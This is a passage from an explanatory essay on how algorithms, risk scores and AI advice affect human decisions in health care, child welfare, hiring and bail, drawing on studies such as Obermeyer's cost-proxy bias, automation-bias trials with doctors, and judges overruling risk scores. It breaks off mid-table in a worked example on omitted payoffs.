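
Although the algorithm did not use race, the choice of what to predict put Black patients at a disadvantage. The programme was for people with the greatest need for care, which insurers' records don't measure. The records do show spending, which usually rises with illness, so the developers trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs. However, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work and childcare kept some Black patients from getting care,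 and that distrust and discrimination also contributed. An algorithm that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

The algorithm predicted costs accurately. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs the following year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Anyone who tested only its cost predictions, which its developers had trained it to make, would have found little wrong. The researchers found the error only when they compared the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results.

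They then trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted:

| What the algorithm predicted | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

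All three predicted both cost and illness fairly well by the usual standards, but the share of Black patients in the group that would get help was nearly twice as high with the last as with the first.

The proxy had been wrong for one group from the start, and nobody had been trying to raise a patient's score, so this was not quite Goodhart's law. As a safeguard, doctors saw extra information about the patients referred to them and could use their judgement. Of the patients enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling the same number of people at each score by lottery would have made the figure 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Filling those places with the people who had the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%. The doctors' discretion did very little to correct the error, though they may not deserve all the blame, because administrative rules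 also affected who enrolled.

Changing the algorithm's target did much more to reduce the disparity. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported at the time that the researchers and the manufacturer were still working on a fix. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule that required hospitals and insurers that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by tools like this one.

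The records are more than ten years old, and the algorithm was far simpler than today's AI. But a more capable model trained to predict cost would have made the same mistake, even if it predicted cost more accurately.

### Does a risk score change what people care about?

Even an accurate score that predicts the right thing could distort a decision. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial needs to know how likely the defendant is to abscond or be arrested again, but must also consider the defendant's liberty, job and family, which no score covers. If seeing the risk as a number makes the judge give it more weight, those other considerations will count for less.

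If people detain more defendants after seeing a score, it is hard to tell whether they have become more worried about risk or have learned that these defendants were riskier than they had thought. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, designed an experiment to separate these two explanations.

The analysis covers 2,140 members of the American public, recruited online. About half considered real defendants awaiting trial, and the rest considered applicants for a government home-improvement loan, where the aim of helping poorer households competes with the risk of default. In each group, some participants saw only a short profile of each defendant or applicant, while others also saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk as a percentage, without a recommended decision.

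Green and Chen then divided the participants again. A quarter estimated the risk for 40 defendants each, with a bonus for accuracy, and three-quarters made yes-or-no decisions about 30 defendants each. Nobody did both, because asking participants to estimate the risk would have made them think about it more. Green and Chen used the average estimate from participants who had seen the same information to work out how risky a defendant seemed to those making decisions.

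| | Pretrial, no score | Pretrial, with score | Loans, no score | Loans, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of risk | 40.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Quality of estimates (1 is perfect) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Detained or refused a loan | 44.5% | 42.1% | 22.1% | 23.1% |

The scores improved people's estimates in both settings. In the loan setting, however, people who saw the score refused just as many applicants, even though they thought applicants were much less likely to default. Green and Chen calculated that people who hadn't seen the score would refuse 8.7% of applicants they gave a 30% risk of default, while people who had seen it would refuse 18.8%. In their simulations, better estimates alone would have cut refusals from 22.2% to 14.9%, but when the change in how people weighed risk was also included, refusals rose to 23.2%.

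In the pretrial setting, seeing the score made participants' decisions depend more on perceived risk. It lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%, and raised it by 8.7 points for one with a perceived risk of 60%. In the simulations, this change reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, so the gap between them widened from 5.6 to 7.5 points. But the share of low-risk people whom participants wrongly detained, roughly speaking, also fell, from 27.4% to 24.2%. Someone who thinks people usually give risk too little weight could call the change an improvement.

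Participants didn't seem to notice any change. Those who had seen the scores expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't, although their decisions gave risk more weight.

This is the most direct test of whether a score crowds out other considerations, and it fits Chang and colleagues' finding that people favour whichever side of a trade-off is given as a number. But there are other possible explanations. People deciding on loans may turn down the fifth of applicants who look worst, whatever percentage they would put on the risk if asked. A score that lowered everyone's estimates of risk would then leave refusals unchanged, even if nobody had become more afraid of default. And if the score made participants agree more closely about each defendant, their decisions would follow the average estimate more closely even if each of them weighed risk as before. Green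 and Chen say that their data rule out some alternatives, such as people becoming more confident in their estimates. Testing the remaining explanations would require both an estimate and a decision from each person, which the design had to avoid collecting.

The participants were also not judges. Green and Chen cite an experiment in which 340 judges passed sentence in an imaginary case. Seeing a risk score made them more likely to jail a poor defendant and less likely to jail a well-off one. This shows that scores can influence experts too. It doesn't show whether the judges changed their values or only their estimates.

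### Doctors who accept bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine despite signs that it is wrong. It can lead people to act on a false alarm or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Researchers first studied it in settings such as aircraft cockpits. It is a concern again with language models, because they give reasons for their advice that usually sound good.

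*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. The researchers gave half the doctors access to sound advice and planted serious errors in the other half's advice on three of the cases.

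NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes two groups of doctors, one offered sound advice and the other flawed advice. About 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to consult it. Those offered sound advice scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered flawed advice. Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the other group.

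Those averages include the three cases in which the second group also had good advice. If its doctors did as well on those as the first group, they got about 62% of the cases with planted errors right. So the bad advice misled some of them, but most still reached the right answer.

Whether the advice does harm overall depends on how often it is wrong and how well doctors do without it. Errors in half of all cases would be extraordinary in practice, and the trial had no group of doctors working without AI. If a doctor alone would be right 80% of the time, then on these rough figures the advice would still help on average unless it was wrong in more than about a third of cases. But an average benefit doesn't help the patients who get the wrong diagnosis, and doctors get less practice in catching mistakes when a model makes fewer of them.

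*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy in a second trial. Seventy-two doctors worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three again contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical rating of the advice and a coloured traffic light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

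The ratings came from three other AI models. The doctors may have used a red light as a reason to think harder, or transferred their trust from one machine to another. Both would produce the same results in this trial as long as the ratings were good, but the results would differ if all the models made the same mistake and the light was green.

### A target of one per cent

The doctors who followed bad advice in these trials could have rejected it. Staff at naviHealth, an American company that manages care after hospital stays, may have had less choice. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. UnitedHealth, which owns naviHealth, is the largest provider of Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of America's public health insurance for older people.

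On the health news site STAT, Ross and Herman described a patient called Walter, whose stay the algorithm predicted would last 16.6 days. A medical director at naviHealth cited that figure in arguing that Walter no longer met the conditions for coverage, and two days later the insurer refused further payment. STAT also obtained documents showing that managers set targets. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, case managers in 2022 had to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected. In 2023 the company narrowed this to 1%.

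For a patient with Walter's prediction, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to each patient, a case manager would have almost no room to make allowances for somebody who could not yet climb the stairs at home. If it applied to the average of a manager's cases, some patients could stay longer if others left early. In the *Amended Complaint (2024)*, patients' families allege that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the predictions.

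UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to decide coverage. It told Healthcare Dive that those decisions follow the government's Medicare criteria and the terms of the member's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit. The families of two deceased patients filed the case in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. A judge let part of it go ahead in February 2025, and the court later refused the company's request to limit the evidence it must hand over (Becker's Payer Issues, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). Neither ruling decided whether the allegations are true.

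The families also claim that patients who appealed against denials based on nH Predict won more than 90% of the time. Few patients appeal, and those who do probably have better cases, so the share of all denials that were wrong may be lower. But it would be strange for an insurer to lose so often if somebody had looked carefully at each patient first.

If the allegations are right, this is the clearest example here of people losing the authority to use their judgement. The case managers might have disagreed with the algorithm every day and still obeyed it. The usual advice to keep a human in charge of the decision would not have helped, because the case managers were already nominally in charge.

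Such a target would also spoil the evidence about whether the algorithm works. If staff made sure that patients left on the predicted day, the records would make the predictions look more and more accurate, whatever happened to the patients after they went home.

### Screeners who overruled the score

A mistake in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created something close to an experiment on whether trained staff notice a bad score. People there phone a hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect, and a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20. When the tool predicted a very high risk that the county would have to remove a child from home, it marked the report for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's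 approval to close it.

The county later discovered that a technical fault had given the tool wrong data, often a zero where a family had a history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated what the scores should have been and compared both the correct and the faulty scores with what the workers did. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017.

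The workers did pay attention to the tool. They sent about 45% of reports for investigation both before and after they started using it, but they chose differently. Among reports that deserved the mandatory label, the share they sent for investigation rose from 58% to 71%.

They didn't follow it blindly, though. Among reports that displayed a score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation when the true score was higher than the one displayed, compared with around 30% of the others. Their choices seem to have been good. When social workers visited the families, they opened a case for more than half of those whose risk the tool had underestimated, but for only 15% of the others in that range.

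Workers were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label and 57% of those that had it by mistake, so they did distinguish between the two. Some of the families in the mislabelled reports may have needed a visit anyway. In a later analysis, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found a slight automation bias where closing a report needed a supervisor's approval. Elsewhere the workers mostly overrode the tool appropriately, and their decisions produced much smaller racial and economic disparities than the tool alone would have.

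De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers succeeded partly because they could still look up the county's records and hear what the caller said, which gave them the correct history even when the tool did not have it. The other reason they suggest is that the workers had learned the job before the tool existed. Most of the errors in the scores were small, so the workers may never have realised the tool was faulty. They may have avoided being misled just by forming their own view of each family and giving the score limited weight.

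Child welfare staff in Douglas County, Colorado, mostly ignored an algorithm's risk scores. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. The county gave some teams, chosen at random, access to a new algorithm. They reviewed the family's history and the report, came to a view, and only then looked at the score.

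The researchers found just two cases in which the score changed the decision. In both, a high score led the team to act on a report it had been going to close. Nobody questioned a score that matched the team's view, but people usually explained why a conflicting score must be wrong, for example because it relied on old records or didn't account for a recent divorce. They found mid-range scores useless. One of them said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me."

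Their reasons were often sensible. A report may not need a new investigation if a social worker is already visiting the family, and the algorithm had no information from the report itself. But the score was still informative, because children who scored 20 had a 35% chance of being removed from home within two years, compared with less than 5% for those who scored below 9. People who accept a score only when it agrees with their own judgement don't learn anything from it. Overall, Eiermann and colleagues found no relationship between the scores and the teams' decisions.

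The difference between these caseworkers and the doctors in Pakistan is more likely to be because the caseworkers discussed each report with colleagues and had committed themselves before they saw the score than because of time pressure. Other research has linked time pressure to automation bias, but these two groups spent similar amounts of time, with 12.5 minutes per case for the doctors and about 12 minutes per report for the Colorado teams. The tasks also differed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most evidence of automation bias comes from diagnosis, where there is a right answer to find. When people have to forecast what somebody will do, studies more often find the opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people stop relying on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

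### What happened to the endoscopists?

The workers in Allegheny County could rely on a skill they had learned before they began using the score. The best-known evidence on whether such a skill survives years of disuse comes from medicine.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can draw a box around anything suspicious in the video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It is a useful proxy because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

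Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI at four centres in Poland in the three months before the centres introduced AI of this kind and the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If the doctors had got used to waiting for the box to appear, they might well have looked less carefully without it.

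The study can't establish this, because it compared two periods and other things may have changed between them. The patients in the second period may have been healthier, or the season may have made a difference. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, noted that the centres carried out nearly twice as many colonoscopies in total after they introduced the AI, so the doctors may just have been more tired. Three months is also a short time for someone with years of experience to lose a skill. A drop in attention seems more plausible, and attention could recover quickly. Researchers could test this by taking the AI away for good and seeing whether the detection rate went back up.

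*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence that doctors perform worse unaided after using AI. But Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. They studied only six doctors and didn't assign them to groups at random, so their evidence is no stronger than the Polish result. Both results could be true, since a beginner who sees hundreds of boxes around real adenomas may learn what to look for, while an expert who already knows gains little and may stop searching.

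The benefit of using AI is also uncertain. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that randomised trials led people to expect higher detection rates with AI, but that more recent studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on this.

### Learning to program with AI

Experienced doctors have a skill to lose. New programmers may never acquire it, which is the fear behind Catalini and colleagues' missing junior loop.

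In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published an experiment run at the AI company Anthropic. They asked 52 software engineers, most of them fairly junior, to complete tasks with a programming library the engineers had never used. Half could use an AI assistant. Straight afterwards, all of them took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%. The AI users had finished the tasks slightly sooner, but the difference could have been chance. Those who had asked the AI to explain things did better in the quiz than those who had let it write the code. The result resembles the one with school pupils in Turkey, except that these were professionals who knew that a quiz was coming.

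A quiz taken a few minutes later is a poor guide to someone's skill after a year. *When the Scaffold Stays On (2026)* covers a longer period but gives weaker evidence about causes. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practising competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't record who used AI, so the study relies on practice patterns that suggest AI use. Stronger patterns were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among users linked to the teams for two elite international contests. For some of the elite programmers, a bigger shift towards these patterns was associated with better performance in contests that banned AI.

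The study's explanation is that some people use AI in place of practice while others use it to practise better, and that contests without AI select the second group. Alternatively, people who were losing interest may have improved more slowly and also turned to AI. Either way, the two kinds of user could submit equally good code, so an employer who saw only the code could not tell them apart.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development (2026)* shows the same problem outside programming. In its experiment, people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was removed. People who were struggling probably asked more, which would explain some of this result, though the researchers had measured everyone's starting ability in the first round.

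Nobody knows how much AI affects learning in ordinary workplaces. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation (2026)* explains why. Controlled studies can test what people can do without AI, but only in small groups. Company records cover millions of users, but they show people applying skills they already have, often with AI's help, and don't show whether anyone is gaining new ones. A country's output could rise for years while its supply of new experts shrank, and the usual statistics would not reveal it. The paper adds that the evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

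### Does a lost skill matter if the tool is always there?

Few people mind that they can no longer do long division quickly. If AI is always available and always at least as good as the person was, losing the skill does no harm, except perhaps the loss of some satisfaction.

Whether an AI tool benefits patients overall depends partly on how often doctors work without it. Suppose a doctor's adenoma detection rate rises from 28% to 32% with the tool on, but falls to 22% without it. Patients as a group are then better off only if the tool is on for more than 60% of examinations. A hospital with one machine for four equally busy rooms would reach only about 25%, so its patients would be worse off overall. These figures are invented, apart from the fall to 22%, but any hospital could work out its own.

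The skill may also matter while the tool is running. An AI that draws boxes on a video can only find what the camera shows, and the doctor still has to steer the camera and look behind the folds of the bowel. If relying on the AI makes the doctor hurry, the AI will miss more too. Whenever a tool does one part of a job and a person does the rest, habits formed in one part can affect the other.

Knowing how to read a family's records for themselves matters most when workers are deciding whether to overrule the tool. Unlike a pocket calculator, which almost never needs overruling, the Allegheny screening tool did need it, and this skill helped the workers do it. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who joined the hotline after 2016, and have always had a score in front of them, would have done as well. The county could find out at little cost by training some recruits without the score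 for their first few months, then comparing how the two groups handle practice cases in which the score is wrong.

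## Is unaided human judgement any better?

Psychologists have compared human predictions with formulas for decades, and the formulas usually do at least as well. The call workers in Allegheny County judged families well enough to avoid being misled by a faulty score. If most people judged that well, a profession would clearly lose something by letting scores decide. But if judgement is erratic and biased, replacing it with a score may spare patients, defendants and job applicants a lot of mistakes.

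### Formulas against experts

The American psychologist Paul Meehl made this case in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways of turning information about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, somebody thinks the information over, perhaps with colleagues, while in the mechanical method a fixed procedure such as an equation combines it. The information can include an interviewer's ratings, so a mechanical prediction may still depend on human impressions.

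Meehl found about twenty studies that compared expert judgement with formulas, on questions such as who would do well in training or break parole. In nearly all of them the formula did as well as the experts or better. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies, in which formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts were clearly ahead in only eight studies, and nearly half had no clear winner. In a later preface to his book, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl put the exceptions to this pattern at no more than 5%.

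An advantage of 10% is modest, but even a formula that only matches an expert is usually much cheaper. Grove and colleagues also found that experts did worse relative to formulas when they had information from interviews, where a human might expect to have an advantage.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that even a crude formula can predict better than people. In one of his examples, students at the University of Illinois predicted postgraduates' grades from ten pieces of information about each. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, while a formula that gave all ten pieces equal weight reached 0.60. Researchers also built a formula to imitate each student's predictions, and these imitations averaged 0.50, better than the students themselves. A formula applies a person's rules the same way every time, without the lapses caused by tiredness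 or distraction.

Dawes thought people were good at choosing what to look at and bad at adding it up. On this view, a formula still needs human judgement, but mostly before it is first used.

Meehl gave a famous example of when to overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week, but somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for the injury, so it is sensible to ignore its prediction. But people who are free to overrule a formula may mistake too many other facts for equally good reasons to do so.

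Medical diagnosis may be a broader exception. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) compares doctors' judgement with simple rules that help them decide whether a patient has a particular disease. In the few studies available, the rules were rarely better. Usually one method cleared more patients but missed more cases of disease, probably because the rules and the doctors had different thresholds for calling a case positive.

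### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Many of these studies compared predictions on paper. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) looked at what happened when managers could overrule a test in the course of their jobs. They used data from 15 firms that hired people for simple service work, similar to data entry or answering calls. Staff turnover was a serious problem because the firms paid for several weeks of training and the median worker stayed only 99 days.

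The firms introduced an online questionnaire that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers were supposed to consider the rating but could hire whomever they liked. After the firms began using the questionnaire, new workers stayed in their jobs about 25% longer.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant with a worse test rating while one with a better rating went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. The managers who made the most exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher went with stays about 6% shorter. If managers had made exceptions because they noticed something the test had missed, those who made the most should have ended up with the best workers.

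One innocent explanation is that some managers may have hired a yellow applicant only after the green ones had turned them down. Hoffman and colleagues couldn't see job offers, so they checked this by looking at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. The result was clearer when managers had hired a red applicant first. Passed-over greens then stayed about 14% longer than the reds, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. The check isn't perfect, because applicants who are still available in a later month may have few other options and so be less likely to leave.

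The researchers had figures for output per hour for about a quarter of the hires. Exceptions did not noticeably improve output in this group, which suggests that the managers were not giving up some loyalty to get faster workers.

The managers had little chance to learn from their mistakes, because they generally didn't supervise the people they hired. The jobs they were filling were also simple and solitary, and Hoffman and colleagues caution that a manager's impressions may be worth more when the job is complex. They cite a study in which reviewers of scientific proposals noticed signs of quality that didn't show in CVs or other figures.

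### Judges who overruled a risk score

Bail is a good place to compare people with algorithms because judges make the same kind of decision thousands of times. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on several years of arrests in New York City. In their simulations, using it to choose whom to detain cut crime (including failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. The judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest.

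New York's judges had not seen this algorithm's scores. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 judges who did see a risk score and a recommendation, using 37,855 cases from a large city in the eastern United States between 2016 and 2020. The judges overruled the algorithm in 18% of cases, detaining 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and releasing 54% of those it recommended detaining.

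A lenient judge will often overrule an algorithm without disagreeing about who is risky. To allow for this, Angelova and colleagues compared the misconduct rate among defendants each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested again.

They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, although that figure could easily be off by 14 points or more. The misconduct rate among the defendants the judges released was 15.9%, and the researchers estimate that it would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everybody. (Total misconduct would still have risen,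 from about 13 cases per 100 defendants to nearly 15, because more people would have been free.)

A judge who does worse than chance must be detaining people who are safer than average. Money bail may be one cause. If a judge sets a sum without knowing what the defendant can afford, a risky defendant who can pay goes home, while a safe one who can't stays in jail. The weaker judges used money bail more often, and did particularly badly when they used it.

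### What did the better judges know?

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. To find out why, Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm with all the others. The two groups overruled it about equally often and for defendants with similar records. Years of experience made no clear difference. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group.

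Much as Dawes had done, the researchers then built a model for each group that predicted its decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The two models performed almost identically, so the groups seem to have used those facts in much the same way. But the better judges outperformed their model, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. Information the algorithm didn't have therefore seems to have helped the better judges and harmed the weaker ones' decisions.

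Much of that information was in the report that every judge received. The report gave the defendant's address and telephone number, described the charge in detail and included any warnings from court staff, for example that the defendant was a threat to a witness. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact did much to predict misconduct. They paid less attention to the warnings, which were more informative. When the researchers surveyed the judges, the weaker ones put far more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and money.

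The weaker judges also overreacted to bad news, mistaking it for the kind of exceptional evidence Meehl called a broken leg. After they heard a case in which somebody on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed.

This evidence about causes is only suggestive. The better judges were 9.3 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision. Some of their success may have come from helping defendants stay out of trouble, which a ranking of defendants cannot do, rather than from predicting who would get into it.

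The judges also had little opportunity to look further. They usually decided from the report before the hearing, which tended to last less than five minutes. A judge who had an hour with each defendant might do better, or might just react to more irrelevant details.

Judges may also follow an algorithm for reasons other than accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little. Porter's theory of numbers as a defence would predict this pattern.

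### The four-hour target

A target is a closer test of Goodhart's law than a hiring test or risk score, because it puts pressure on everything a department does instead of informing one decision. From 2004, English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the requirement to 95% in 2010.

Hospitals were under considerable pressure to meet the target. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) reports that in 2011–12 a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment it received for treating a patient. Managers could also lose their jobs. A medical student complained that patients' names lit up on a screen after three hours and that managers appeared after three and a half. The student said the managers didn't care if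 a patient was having a heart attack, as long as he was moved elsewhere.

In 2006, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood documented hospitals gaming waiting-time targets. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of treating them in time. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. But a 2009 study by Steven Kelman and John Friedman, which tested for side effects across English hospitals, found large improvements in waiting times and no evidence of the distortions critics had predicted. Both findings could be right, since some hospitals can cheat without making care worse on average.

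Neither finding shows whether patients were better off. Gruber and colleagues tried to find out using records of 24.7 million visits between 2011 and 2013. They had no systematic waiting-time records from before the target, and no exempt English hospitals to compare with. However, the records show a huge spike in patients leaving the department just before four hours. The researchers used data on patients who left well before or well after that point to estimate how many would have left at each time without the target.

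They also had to account for changes in which patients left before four hours. People who need five hours in an emergency department tend to be sicker than those who need three and a half. If staff hurry some of them out before four hours, the death rate among patients who leave before then will rise even if the target has no effect on anyone's health.

Suppose 2% of the patients who would have left before four hours anyway die within a month, and 4% of those who would have stayed longer. If a quarter of the patients now leaving before four hours come from the second group, the expected death rate is 2.5%. If the actual rate is 2.1%, the target has prevented about four deaths per 1,000 patients. The real estimates were similar:

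| Outcome for affected patients | Estimated effect of the target |
|---|---|
| Time in the emergency department | −21 minutes (8%) |
| Admission to a hospital ward | +4.6 percentage points (12%) |
| Tests in the emergency department | +4.6% |
| Procedures after admission | No clear change |
| Cost of care over 30 days | About +5% |
| Deaths within 30 days | −0.4 percentage points (14%) |
| Deaths within a year | About −3% |

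The extra admissions look like the kind of distortion people would expect from Goodhart's law. Doctors sent more patients to wards, apparently to meet the time limit, and these patients received little extra treatment there, but fewer patients died.

### Why would a crude target save lives?

Shorter waits are the most likely explanation for the fall in deaths. Waiting times and deaths fell more among patients with more serious diagnoses, but their admissions didn't rise more. When wards were crowded, the target caused fewer extra admissions but reduced waits and deaths by about as much as on other days. Gruber and colleagues acknowledge in their VoxEU summary that these comparisons don't prove cause. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* describes separate evidence from more than five million patients in England, among whom there was one extra death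 for every 82 whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after they arrived.

If delay can kill, almost any honest way of shortening waits will help patients. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, strong incentives make sense when the measured and unmeasured work complement each other in this way. Even Mr Jones may have benefited if the managers' impatience got him to a heart specialist sooner.

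Doctors also still wanted their patients to live, and the target added pressure to reduce waiting times without removing that motive. A doctor concentrating on one patient can easily underestimate how much another half-hour matters to the people in the queue, and the target may have helped correct for this. The easiest way to meet it happened to do some good, as at the Texas schools that had to teach their weakest students.

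The study estimates only what would happen if the deadline disappeared while staffing and computer systems stayed the same, so it doesn't cover the whole policy. Time spent in an ambulance outside isn't counted, because the clock starts when a patient enters the department. The researchers assume that the target didn't affect patients who left within three hours and that staff didn't pick out healthier patients to hurry. The hurried patients seem to have had slightly worse medical histories than the others, which would make the estimate of lives saved too low.

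### The outcomes nobody sees

Defenders of judgement can reply that most of these studies score people on the outcome the algorithm was built to predict. The company behind the hiring test advertised it as a way to reduce turnover, and turnover was the main outcome Hoffman and colleagues measured. The health-care algorithm that overlooked sick Black patients would also have looked excellent if scored on how well it predicted costs.

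Even if everyone agrees on which outcome to measure, researchers often see it for only some of the cases. Economists call this the selective labels problem. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody knows whether they would have missed one if released.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records and the same risk score. A judge detains 20 of them because they have made threats and releases the other 80, of whom eight, or 10%, commit misconduct. If ten of the 20 would have committed misconduct, the judge prevented ten cases, whereas detaining 20 people at random would have prevented fewer than four on average. But somebody who assumed that the detained defendants were like the released ones would expect only two of the 20 to have committed misconduct, and would wrongly conclude that the judge had done no better than chance.

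Researchers can correct for this because courts often assign cases to judges more or less by chance. Kleinberg and colleagues started with the most lenient judges. Suppose one judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80 of a similar 100. The researchers can remove the ten defendants whom the algorithm rates riskiest from the lenient judge's 90. They know how the remaining 80 behaved, so they can compare them with the stricter judge's 80 without guessing how anyone in jail would have behaved.

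Angelova and colleagues instead extended a trend across judges. Suppose that, among defendants with low scores, misconduct is 10% for judges who release 80% of them and 12% for judges who release 90%. If the trend continues, it would be 14% for a judge who released them all. That is also the estimate for the algorithm if it would release everyone in that group.

If the researchers had ignored the random assignment and allowed for every possibility about the detained defendants, anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges could have done worse than the algorithm. When they extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judges and made cautious assumptions about the rest, the share was still at least 87%. Selective labels therefore probably don't explain the result, though a simple comparison of released defendants would have proved very little.

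### The aims nobody scores

The other problem is omitted payoffs, aims that matter to the decision but are missing from the outcome. Suppose a judge can release only one of two defendants. Anna has a 20% risk of misconduct and is the only carer for two children. Ben has a 15% risk and lives alone. Misconduct would cause 100 units of harm, jailing Anna 30 and jailing Ben 10.

| Decision | Expected harm from misconduct | Harm from jail | Total |
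|---|---|---|---|
| Release Anna, jail Ben | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Release Ben, jail Anna | 15 | 30 | 45 |

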